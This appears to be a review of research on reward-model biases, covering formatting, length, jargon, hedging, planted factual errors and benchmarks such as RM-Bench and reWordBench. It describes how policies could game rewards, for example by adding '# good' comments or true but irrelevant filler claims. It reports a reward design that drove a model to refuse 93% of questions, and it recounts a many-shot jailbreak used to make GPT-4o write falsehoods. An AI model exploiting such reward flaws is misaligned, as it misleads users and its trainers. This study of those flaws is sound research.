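The bold and list columns come from separate training runs. Even the largest dose in the table is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, most of the effect came from the first 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs.

The loss function may explain why so few pairs are enough. In an ordinary pair, the reward model can lower its loss by learning something about the content. The two answers in a planted pair have the same content, so the loss stays at 0.69, its value for a tie, until the model scores the formatting. Deleting the other formatted answers from the data probably helped too, because it left no examples of a formatted answer losing. In a normal dataset, some bulleted answers lose to better prose, so the same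 planted pairs might have less effect. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a format preference from very few examples, but it doesn't measure how many biased pairs an ordinary dataset contains.

In the first row of the table, the reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs, although the researchers had removed bold text from its training data. That rate is only just outside the range that chance would produce. If the preference is real, it may come from the language model they built the reward model on.

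### Where reward models and people differ

Zhang and colleagues' 50% benchmark assumes that formatting should make no difference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) instead compared reward models with people, testing five attributes: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Jargon and vagueness change more than the layout, but neither makes an answer more useful to someone who asked a plain question.

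GPT-4o wrote the pairs for 100 questions per attribute, using the double rewrite that Reber and colleagues proposed. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork v0.2.

| Attribute | What the edit adds | How often reward models prefer the edited answer | How often people prefer it |
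|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Lists or numbered points | 89.5% | Equally often |
| Length | More words | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | About 61% | Much less often |
| Jargon | Unneeded technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models favored long, vague and jargon-filled answers much more than people did. They matched people on structure and nearly matched them on sycophancy.

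Matching percentages can hide disagreement, because two judges may each choose the edited answer half the time but in different pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also counted the pairs in which the reward model and the human majority chose different answers. This disagreement rate averaged 39.4% across the five attributes. For sycophancy it was 40.6%, even though the reward model and humans chose the edited answer at similar rates overall. It was only 12.6% for structure and above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

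If a reward model chose the jargon-filled version in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%, independently of each other, they would disagree by chance on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49% of pairs. The actual disagreement was slightly higher, so there is no sign that the reward models could detect which answers the jargon had made worse. For structure, the same calculation gives 19% disagreement. The observed 12.6% is lower, but most of the agreement arises because both reward models and people nearly always choose the structured version.

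The human votes were noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that scores a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it cannot fall below 67%. The rate for length was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the pairs had a unanimous vote. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous on 25%. Raters could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity less likely, so their votes were probably less arbitrary than the 16% suggests. Still, the human majority on any one length pair is weak evidence. The overall rate of 33.7% is more reliable because it averages over 89 pairs, and 60.1% is well outside its margin of error.

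The vagueness result needs more caution. The questions were about research on language processing and needed expert judges, so the researchers cast the votes themselves, knowing what they were testing. The one vague answer they print reads like a list of headed categories, while the specific answer is in prose. If the rewriter usually turned vague answers into lists, some of the apparent preference for vagueness is actually a preference for structure. Rewriting twice would not remove this error, because the list appears only in the vague version.

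Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the counterfactual pairs, where jargon was the main difference. This is probably because answers with technical terms are often also more expert, and the raters chose them for that. The reward models' rate of 47.5% is closer to the rate in the training data. The models seem to have learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality, even though people dislike it when it adds nothing.

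### Length

Length is the oldest known case of format gaming, and researchers still test for it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it by counting characters, and also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A correlation between length and reward is hard to interpret because longer answers are often better. Reber and colleagues therefore suspected that much of the reported bias was an artefact.

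Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, dealt with this by using school mathematics problems, where they could check which answers were correct. For each problem, they collected a wrong solution averaging 184 words and a correct one averaging 171. They then had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long. In all five reward models they tested, that rate differed significantly between the short and long versions.

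The direction of the bias varied between models. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct and wrong solutions were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that one was long, because it rewarded length. Several newer models, including some near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, became less accurate when the correct solution was long. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Length is no reason to prefer a wrong solution to one that is still correct, though some of the penalty may be deserved, since padding is unpleasant to read and the expansion could have introduced mistakes.

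These results also show that a correlation can mislead. Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, among those that overcorrected, even though its rewards on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of +0.27 with length, which would suggest a mild preference for long answers. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation was +0.61, and the controlled test also showed a preference for long answers.

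Developers can no longer assume that a reward model favours long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models trained on the older Skywork data favoured longer answers on everyday questions, while Fein and colleagues found that several newer models favoured shorter ones on mathematics. Developers therefore have to test each model on the kind of prompt it will score.

### Changing both answers

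To see how reward models cope when both answers change, Wu and colleagues applied the 28 transformations of reWordBench to pairs from RewardBench. The transformations fall into three groups:

- Nine controlled edits follow fixed templates. One adds quotation marks, and another appends a random web address.
- Ten naturalistic edits imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and errors from speech recognition. They may alter the meaning slightly.
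- Nine targeted edits apply only to programming, mathematics or safety questions.

Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All were among the best on RewardBench in December 2024. For eight of the edits, the table gives the best and worst changes in ranking accuracy among the ten models, in percentage points.

| Edit | Best result | Worst result |
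|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and both answers | +4 | −2 |
| One word deleted at random from the prompt and from each answer | +1 | −4 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | +6 | −17 |
| The better answer quoted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | −3 | −43 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | +22 | −20 |
| "# bad" after every line of the correct program, "# good" after every line of the wrong one | −35 | −86 |
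| Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | −17 | −78 |
| Answer formats exchanged in mathematics (Swap Format) | +1 | −23 |

Quotation marks and missing words did little damage. In the two rows with comments, the effect depended on whether both programs carried the same label. Four of the ten models moved by 3 points or less when both carried "# bad", but every model lost at least 35 points when the labels differed.

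A rise in accuracy can be a sign of poor robustness. QRM-Llama3.1-8B gained 22 points, from 70% to 91%, when both programs carried "# bad". The comments contain no information about which program works, so they should not change the rankings of a model that judges the code itself. Averaging rises and falls would make a model like QRM-Llama3.1-8B look more robust than it is.

The accuracy after an edit also matters. Random guessing gives 50%, so a reward model that falls to about 50% can no longer tell the answers apart. Wu and colleagues saw this when they replaced letters with ones from other alphabets that look the same to people, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". One 8-billion-parameter model fell from 90% to 51%. Accuracy far below 50% means the model is following a false cue. With the "good" and "bad" comments, the smallest of the ten models chose the correct program only 10% of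 the time, down from 96%. Only the second kind of failure gives a policy something to exploit, since it could learn to write "# good" after every line.

The scalar model that was most accurate on the unedited test lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench rank might therefore have chosen a different one if the test had been changed slightly.

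### The Swap Format test

Swap Format is the edit in reWordBench most like the format gaming a policy might do. It uses an accidental pattern in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where every correct final answer is in a typeset box and every wrong one is under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore rank all the pairs correctly by looking for the box and ignoring the mathematics.

In one problem, triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle, with AB as the diameter and an angle of 14° at A. The angle at C is a right angle, so the angle at B is 180° − 90° − 14° = 76°. The correct solution explains this and puts 76° in a box. The wrong solution states that the angle in a semicircle is always a right angle, concludes that B is 90°, and gives 90 under the heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, so 76° appeared under the heading and 90 in the box, but kept the reasoning and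 the numbers the same. They did this for every mathematics pair and recalculated the ranking accuracy.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which fell to 73%, lost the most accuracy. A larger model from the same family, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 91% to 71%. The generative models also lost accuracy, with the largest Skywork critic falling from 97% to 83%. But InternLM2-20B-reward stayed at about 94%, so a reward model can score this kind of mathematics well without relying on the box. QRM-Llama3.1-8B also hardly changed, but it started at 55%, close to guessing.

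A little algebra shows what these numbers mean. Let c be the number of points by which a reward model scores the correct solution above the wrong one when both have the same format, and let f be the bonus for a box over a heading. If the two effects add up, then:

correct solution wins in the original pair if c + f > 0

correct solution wins after the exchange if c − f > 0

Suppose the bonus f is 2 points. A pair with c = 3 comes out right both times, since 3 + 2 and 3 − 2 are both positive. With c = 1, the original pair comes out right and the exchanged pair comes out wrong. With c = −1, the reward model prefers the wrong mathematics, but the bonus for the box still makes the original pair come out right. The fall in accuracy therefore measures how many pairs have a c between −f and f.

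If both solutions had the same format, the Skywork model's accuracy would lie somewhere between 95%, its original accuracy, and 73%, its accuracy after the exchange. Finding the exact figure would require a third version of the test that uses one format for both solutions.

Wu and colleagues also found that, after the exchange, the raw rewards fell sharply for correct solutions and rose sharply for wrong ones. This is in effect a one-sided measurement, and it supports their explanation that the reward models had learned to reward a particular format. Some other edits hardly changed the rankings but still changed the raw rewards a lot. Wu and colleagues warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable, because training uses the scores as well as the order.

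### When formatting is real quality

One objection is that formatting can make an answer better. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and bold type helps a reader find the step they need. A reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer, so if people prefer the list, the model should score it higher.

The human votes support this objection for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. That would be a strong bias by Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 50%, but people chose the structured version equally often. The objection fails for length and jargon, because people usually preferred the shorter version and the one with less jargon. It seems right to use the human benchmark wherever votes exist, and to treat Zhang and colleagues' win rates as showing which formats a policy could exploit rather than which preferences are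 faults.

Zhang and colleagues reply that even a format people really do like can cause trouble in training, because a policy can add formatting much more easily than it can improve the content. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the reward keeps rising as more formatting is added. If only the first list earns a bonus, every answer will soon have a list, and the policy can then gain more only by improving the content. If each extra heading and bold phrase adds to the bonus, training will keep pushing the policy to add more. Counterfactual pairs that only compare a feature with its absence can't distinguish these cases. A better probe would add formatting in steps and look for the point where people start to object while the reward still rises.

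Formatting can sway human voters as well as reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters spent a few minutes on each comparison, and a tidy answer may look more thorough than it is. If so, the raters and the reward model share the error, and comparing their preferences won't reveal it.

Another approach tests whether formatting can outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A once they put parts of A in bold. One question asked for the length of the shadow of a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave 148.51 metres, and B was better mainly because its notation was more formal. The bold text outweighed that advantage, but many readers would not have cared about the notation anyway.

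Swap Format avoids this doubt because one of the two solutions is wrong. People who like boxes still don't want 90° when the angle is 76°. Fein and colleagues' long and short solutions work in the same way, since a reader who dislikes padding still wants the right result. These tests are the clearest demonstrations that formatting can mislead a reward model, but they need questions with a checkable answer. Passing them is also only a minimal requirement, because a reward model could pass both and still prefer bullet points in a letter of condolence.

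To test whether a reward model has learned when lists are useful, the prompts have to vary as well as the format. Such a model should favour lists for instructions but not for letters or poems. Skywork-V2-8B showed part of this pattern in Wang and colleagues' tests, strongly favouring lists for how-to requests but not over a broad mixture of prompts. Without human votes on both kinds of prompt, we can't tell whether it favoured them by the right amount. Bharadwaj and colleagues did collect votes on structure, but only for single-sentence questions, which lists often suit. Their finding that reward models and people agree about structure may not hold for other kinds of writing.

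## Probes that put errors into well-written answers

Swap Format shows that layout can outweigh a wrong result in mathematics, but many confidently wrong answers concern history, medicine or science, where no final number reveals the mistake. Testing for these requires a false answer that reads as well as the true one. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model because that was inexpensive. A reward model could then choose the better answer by its style without detecting any mistake. The typeset box in RewardBench's mathematics pairs is one such cue, and according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), it favours reward models trained on preference data generated by GPT-4.

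### How RM-Bench plants an error

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write both the original answers and the versions with errors. For the chat part of the benchmark, they took prompts from AlpacaEval and removed 286 that had nothing to do with facts, such as "How are you feeling today?" They had GPT-4o answer the remaining 519, then asked it to put errors into its own answers.

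Chatbots tend to resist requests to state falsehoods, so Liu and colleagues used a many-shot jailbreak, a prompt with so many examples of the unwanted behaviour that the model continues the pattern. Their prompt contained 23 examples, each with a true sentence, a description of the error to introduce, the altered sentence and the words containing the error. One example adds a "middle cruciate ligament" to the two cruciate ligaments of the human knee. Another adds the operating systems CentOS and Ubuntu to a list of web browsers.

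Human annotators then checked that the original answer was correct and that the spoiled one contained a factual error. They dropped any prompt that failed either check, which left only 183 of the 519. This matters because a change is not always an error. One of the 23 examples puts pepper into a recipe for eggs and tomatoes that calls for salt, which alters the dish but hardly makes the answer false.

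For mathematics and programming, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o to each problem instead of inserting errors. They kept one right answer and one wrong one, using known answers or automatic tests to tell them apart. A fourth part, on safety, tests whether a reward model can identify when an assistant should refuse, which has little to do with false statements.

### The three-by-three table

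GPT-4o writes long answers in Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text, by default. Liu and colleagues had it strip the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a concise one. They did this for both the correct and the wrong answer, giving six texts per prompt. The correct chat answers averaged 40 tokens in the concise version, 351 in the plain one and 423 with Markdown.

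Pairing each correct version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer is concise | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each cell is a ranking accuracy over all the prompts, and the score for a condition is the average of its three cells. In the easy condition, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, so a reward model that favors length and Markdown will choose it even without detecting the error in the other answer. In the normal condition, both answers have the same style. In the hard condition, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, so the reward model has to score the correct answer higher despite its plainer style.

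One prompt is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, in which a system is in several states at once, but the wrong answers replace superposition with entanglement, a link between particles. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct one-sentence answer 4.48 points and the same sentence with the wrong term 4.47. Adding an empty closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19 points to 4.66, higher than the score of the shorter correct answer.

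In the normal condition, the correct and wrong answers are only approximately matched. In the chat part, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens, about 16% more than the correct ones, so a preference for length lowers accuracy a little even in this condition. The longer texts also differ in incidental ways. For instance, the plain correct answer about the cat gives the year 1935 and Schrödinger's nationality, and the plain wrong answer gives neither. The concise versions, which average 40 tokens on both sides, are closer to true counterfactual pairs.

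### RM-Bench scores in 2024 and since

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average:

| Part of RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| All four parts | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

The overall hard score of 46.6% attracted attention because guessing would give 50%. The chat scores show how a model can score below chance. When the styles matched, the model chose the correct answer in 80% of comparisons, so it could usually detect the planted error. But it usually chose the wrong answer when that one had the better style. Every hard comparison has an easy counterpart in which the two answers trade styles. Accuracy was 61 points higher on the easy comparisons, so trading styles must have reversed the model's choice in at least 61% of cases.

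A preference for short, plain answers raises a reward model's score in the hard condition, so a high score there isn't enough to show that the model notices errors. SteerLM-70B, which had this preference, scored 68.9% on the hard chat comparisons, twice the Skywork model's score, but only 60.5% on the normal ones and 41.4% on the easy ones, where the preference hurts. The normal score is the better guide to error detection, while the gap between the easy and hard scores indicates how strongly style sways the model, and in which direction.

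The same caution applies to improvements. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a debiasing method that raised one reward model's hard score from 42.4% to 52.6%. The model's easy score fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, and its normal score rose only from 70.6% to 71.2%. The method made the model less sensitive to style but hardly any better at telling true answers from false ones.

Leading reward models have since improved in both respects, and the best no longer score below chance on hard comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 91.9% on easy, 85.7% on normal and 70.1% on hard comparisons, according to results reprinted in *Patterning in Practice*. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version, at 54.8% on hard comparisons, beats the 2024 leader in all three conditions. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Since the easy and normal scores cannot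 exceed 100%, its hard score must be at least 3 × 92.8 − 200 = 78.4%.

Part of the rise may come from changes in the test or in how researchers ran it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists 1,327 prompts in the released benchmark, only 129 of them for chat, whereas the chat percentages from 2024 fit the original 183. It also reports a score of 62.8% for InternLM2-20B-reward on hard comparisons, up from the 50.7% that Liu and colleagues reported for the same model. This 12-point difference is too small to explain the whole improvement. The averages also include the safety part, where the 2024 leader already scored 95.7%, so 92.8% is not a measure of a reward model's factual knowledge.

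### Natural errors and errors made on instruction

RM-Bench's chat errors are all planted, but a policy also makes mistakes unprompted. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds. For its factuality part, the researchers collected answers from nine language models to previously unreleased questions from people's conversations with chatbots. The models wrote some answers from the question alone, so any errors in these were natural. For others, the researchers also instructed the models to make subtle factual errors.

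GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Malik and colleagues then built sets of one accurate and three inaccurate answers, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which was the most accurate. They discarded the sets where Claude didn't pick the answer GPT-4o had labelled accurate, which removed about 30%. The published version has 475 questions.

Each question has four answers, and a reward model gets the question right only if it scores the accurate answer highest, so guessing yields 25%. One question asks about the differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One wrong answer includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, and another gives each team in a Test at least four innings, when the maximum is two. The rest of a wrong answer can be sound, and the error may come well after the opening lines.

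Before settling on a mixture, Malik and colleagues tested reward models on wrong answers with only natural errors, only instructed errors, and both. Reward models did worst on the natural errors. The researchers took this to mean that reward models are good at detecting errors that a language model makes on instruction, though they don't report the size of the difference. Natural errors alone would have left too few questions, so they combined 213 natural cases with 269 instructed ones. The sum, 482, is slightly more than the published total.

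A likely explanation is that a model told to make a mistake starts from the correct answer and changes it. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might write "Perth", which few texts would support. A model that gets the question wrong without being told to is more likely to write "Sydney", because many people make that mistake in writing. A reward model built on a similar language model was probably trained on the same texts and may rate "Sydney" as plausible too.

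Labelling mistakes could also explain part of the difference. The label on an instructed error is based on both the instruction to make an error and GPT-4o's verdict, while the label on a natural error is based only on language models' verdicts. If GPT-4o and Claude both reject a correct answer, a reward model that prefers it unfairly loses a point. RM-Bench's results are consistent with Malik and colleagues' finding, since the Skywork model scored 80.0% on planted chat errors and 65.9% on natural mathematical ones with matching styles, though this may be because mathematics is harder.

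A probe built only from planted errors therefore probably overstates how well a reward model will catch a policy's own mistakes. Failing such a probe is stronger evidence than passing it, because a reward model that misses an error like the knee's third ligament is unlikely to catch subtler ones. Training may widen the gap between detection of planted errors and detection of the policy's own, because the policy gains reward from false statements the reward model misses and loses it for those the model catches. Researchers who use both kinds of error should report the scores separately, because a single average depends on the mix.

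### Factuality scores on RewardBench 2

In Malik and colleagues' results, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, an LLM judge, had the highest factuality score, 87.2%, but still got about 60 of the 475 questions wrong. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller scalar model, scored 84.6%. Among general language models used as judges, Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%. These results are from 2025, and newer general models may do better. Overall scores, which cover all six parts of the benchmark, had changed little by June 2026, when *Skill-RM* reported 85.0% for its own method and 84.1% for the Skywork model.

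Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on factuality, although it had picked the designated answer in all of these sets during filtering. The different prompts may explain this. During filtering, it had to pick the most accurate answer, while the benchmark has a judge either choose the best answer or rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Whether a judge finds the error apparently depends a good deal on whether it is prompted to look for one.

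### Errors that these tests miss

A benchmark can only contain errors that its makers can detect. If GPT-4o and Claude both mark the same false answer as correct, the set may reward that answer. If only one of them does, the set is probably among the discarded 30%, so the filter tends to remove the most deceptive cases.

The labelling model's judgments can also affect the comparison between reward models. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model on two preference datasets, producing two reward models. The one trained on the Tulu data scored 74.3% on factuality and the one trained on the Skywork data scored 62.9%, so they concluded that the Tulu data was better for factuality. However, GPT-4o had chosen the winners in the Tulu pairs and had also labelled the test answers, so some of the advantage could come from learning GPT-4o's judgments, including its mistaken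 ones. Having subject experts check a sample would help to settle this.

Long answers with a single false claim are another difficulty, because a scalar reward model may penalize one bad sentence much less than it rewards twenty good ones. RewardBench 2 has errors deep inside long answers, but an overall accuracy figure does not separate them from errors in the first line. In RM-Bench, a longer wrong answer may repeat its mistake, making it easier to notice. For example, the Markdown version of the wrong answer about the cat mentions entanglement three times. A more precise probe would state the false claim once and add true sentences around it until the reward model no longer preferred the correct version.

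A reward model may also miss an error because it never learned the relevant fact. It reads only the prompt and the answer, so it cannot look up the result of last month's local election, and it may be unable to tell which of two answers names the right winner. Malik and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the same combined training data, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 74.3% on factuality, and one based on the 70B version scored 81.3%. Larger models have probably retained more facts, though they are better in other ways too. The planted errors that Liu and colleagues print mostly concern well-documented subjects, such as the Amazon rainforest and the theory of relativity, so they provide little evidence about obscure ones.

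A rubric, or list of criteria, doesn't give a judge the facts it needs to apply the criteria. If a rubric says an answer should give the correct date, a judge that doesn't know the date can't check it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested small judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters on part of RewardBench 2 and found factuality scores between 43% and 51%. The judges trained to use rubrics scored about 51% without one and 44% to 45% with one.

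### Rewarding supported claims

Developers could have a program check an answer's facts instead of relying on a reward model to judge whether they are plausible. The program splits the answer into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. If it finds support for S of T claims, the answer's precision is S/T. In principle, this addresses two of the gaps above, because a search can supply facts the reward model never learned, and checking each claim can expose a single false sentence in a long answer.

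Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five methods for training language models to be more factual. One of them, FactGRPO, uses this reward:

reward = S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × (a judge's verdict on relevance)

Here a and b are weights, and the released configuration sets a to 0. The first term counts every supported claim, whether or not it helps to answer the question. Suppose a short biography makes five claims, four supported and one false. The first term is 4/6, or 0.67. If the policy adds ten true statements about the history of the person's home town, the term rises to 14/16, or 0.88. The padded answer still contains the false claim, but it scores higher than an answer with four correct claims and no errors, which gets 4/5, or 0.80.

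Amatya and colleagues call true but irrelevant claims filler. They found filler in 36% of the biographies that their FactGRPO model wrote, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. They describe this as reward hacking, but the evidence that the reward favors filler is stronger than the evidence that training made the model produce it. FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range for methods that gave long answers, which went up to 46%. Its biographies also contained slightly fewer claims than those of the untrained model (25.4 against 27.6). The researchers trained it for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original amount, and longer training might have led the model to exploit the reward more.

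The relevance term was supposed to prevent this. Amatya and colleagues added it in their second run but found no measurable benefit. It contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3, so staying on the subject barely raised the policy's reward. A larger weight might work better, but the reward would then rely on a judge's opinion again.

Irrelevant claims also inflate the scores that researchers use to evaluate such methods. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out these claims, the precision of methods that gave long answers fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions. These drops are upper bounds because the filter also removed many relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked its decisions and found that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

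Claim checking can also reject true statements that are hard to verify, because the program treats a claim without retrieved support as false. The two researchers also judged the truth of 300 claims. Where they agreed, the program was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on these judgments would lose reward for many correct but poorly documented facts. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points.

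Other factuality rewards can favour saying very little. KnowRL, for example, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the policy has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 1 point for declining only when p is above two thirds. On 500 short factual questions, the released KnowRL model refused 93% of the time, up from 10% for its starting point, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure leaves out refusals.

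On a common set of tests, none of the five methods improved substantially on the untrained model. FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant gain on biographies after the filter had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH reached the highest precision on biographies by answering in about three words. Amatya and colleagues used one model with 8 billion parameters, trained each method once and often had to stop training early, so their results don't rule out claim checking as part of a reward. But the results show that the reward must also account for whether a claim answers the question and whether the answer leaves out something the user needs.

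## Probes of confident, hedged and agreeable wording

A factual error does more harm when the answer sounds certain, and a user who already believes the error is unlikely to check it. Researchers therefore also test how a reward model's scores change with how certain an answer sounds and whether it agrees with the user. They vary the wording around a factual claim while keeping the claim the same. To test agreement, they have the user state a false belief, then compare the scores of an answer that affirms it and one that corrects it.

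### The penalty on hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) sorted phrases into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They called an answer that contains neither a "plain statement". They had an OpenAssistant reward model score about 30 common phrasings, using 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". They also showed 25 people the openings of answers and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up.

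| Wording | Mean reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Strengthened | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 9.5% |

The reward model scored answers strengthened with phrases such as "I'm certain" 3.2 points below plain statements, and hedged answers another 2.7 points lower. A policy trained on these scores would therefore learn to drop "I'm certain" as well as "maybe". Part of the loss may come from adding any such phrase, but strengthened and hedged answers both contain one, so the uncertainty itself probably explains most of the difference between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.7 points means a predicted preference of about 94% for the strengthened answer. Length is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because Fein and colleagues later found that the same reward model gives higher scores to longer answers.

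People relied on plain statements almost as often as on strengthened ones, which suggests that they take plain statements as confident. A policy that learned to state everything plainly would therefore sound confident even when its answers were guesses.

The reward model scored texts that stopped before naming a city, such as "I think it's". This isolates the wording, but a fragment is an unusual input for a reward model, and the result can't show whether the penalty is smaller when the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues also tested only one reward model, which is small and old by today's standards.

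Zhou and colleagues searched the four preference datasets behind this reward model for the source of the penalty. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of losing texts and 4.47% of winning ones, while strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of losing texts and 2.72% of winning ones. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

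The second half of that conclusion is better supported, since raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. The first half is harder to establish because writers tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. The raters' preference was also slight compared with the reward model's gap of almost 6 points between plain and hedged wording. Either training exaggerated the pattern, or the fragments were too unlike the training data for the scores to be informative.

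A second experiment shows why the penalty matters. Participants answered 50 trivia questions with help from a fictional AI agent and learned after each one whether the agent had been right. During the first 20 questions, the agent gave one group five wrong answers with strengtheners and another group five correct answers with weakeners. In later rounds, when the wording again matched the agent's accuracy, the group that had seen the overconfident answers made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the group that had seen the overcautious ones. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that users recover more easily from an overcautious assistant than from an overconfident one.

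### Identical answers with different confidence scores

In October 2024, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested confidence as a number. They added an instruction to RewardBench prompts that asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and ended each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 8". High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores were from 0 to 3. They compared answers under four conditions:

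| Condition | The two answers | Preference one would want | What reward models preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Winner and loser, without scores | Winner | Usually the winner |
| Confidence reversed | Winner with low confidence, loser with high | Winner | The loser much more often than before |
| Winner twice | The winner with high and with low confidence | High | High |
| Loser twice | The loser with high and with low confidence | Low | High |

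The main test covered ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B. The second is a policy trained directly on preference pairs, and its output probabilities imply a reward. When Leng and colleagues extended the test to other reward models, all of them favoured high confidence to varying degrees. The preference was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a score, so the prompt's wording accounted for some of it.

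The third condition alone would not reveal a fault, because a good answer deserves high confidence. The fourth is more informative, since the reward models favoured a high confidence score on the worse answer too. However, the losing answer in a RewardBench pair is not always wrong. Leng and colleagues print one that explains how to detail a car by washing, waxing, polishing and vacuuming it. The advice is sound, so it would be strange to want the policy to rate its confidence as 2 out of 10. When they built data to retrain reward models against this preference, they met a similar problem and left out pairs in which both answers might reach the same mathematical result. A cleaner version of the fourth condition would use answers known to be false.

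### Crossing confidence with correctness

Rewarding confident wording is often right. When the policy can reliably answer correctly, "It has three" is more useful than "I'm not sure, but I think it has three". If the reward never discouraged hedging, a policy could also attach "possibly" to every claim to avoid penalties for its mistakes. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, addresses this by penalizing excess hedges. The number allowed depends on the caption's length, and each hedge beyond that multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Five excess hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value.

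A fair probe therefore has to vary confidence and correctness separately. Suppose the question is how many chambers a frog's heart has. The correct answer is three, and an invented reward model gives these scores:

| | Direct | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "It has three." 5 points | "I'm not sure, but I think it has three." 2 points |
| Wrong | "It has four." 3 points | "I'm not sure, but I think it has four." 0.5 points |

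When both answers are worded with the same confidence, the reward model scores the correct one higher, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But the direct wrong answer scores 3 points, compared with 2 for the hedged correct one. Hedging the wrong answer also lowers its score by 2.5 points, even though a hedge there would help the user.

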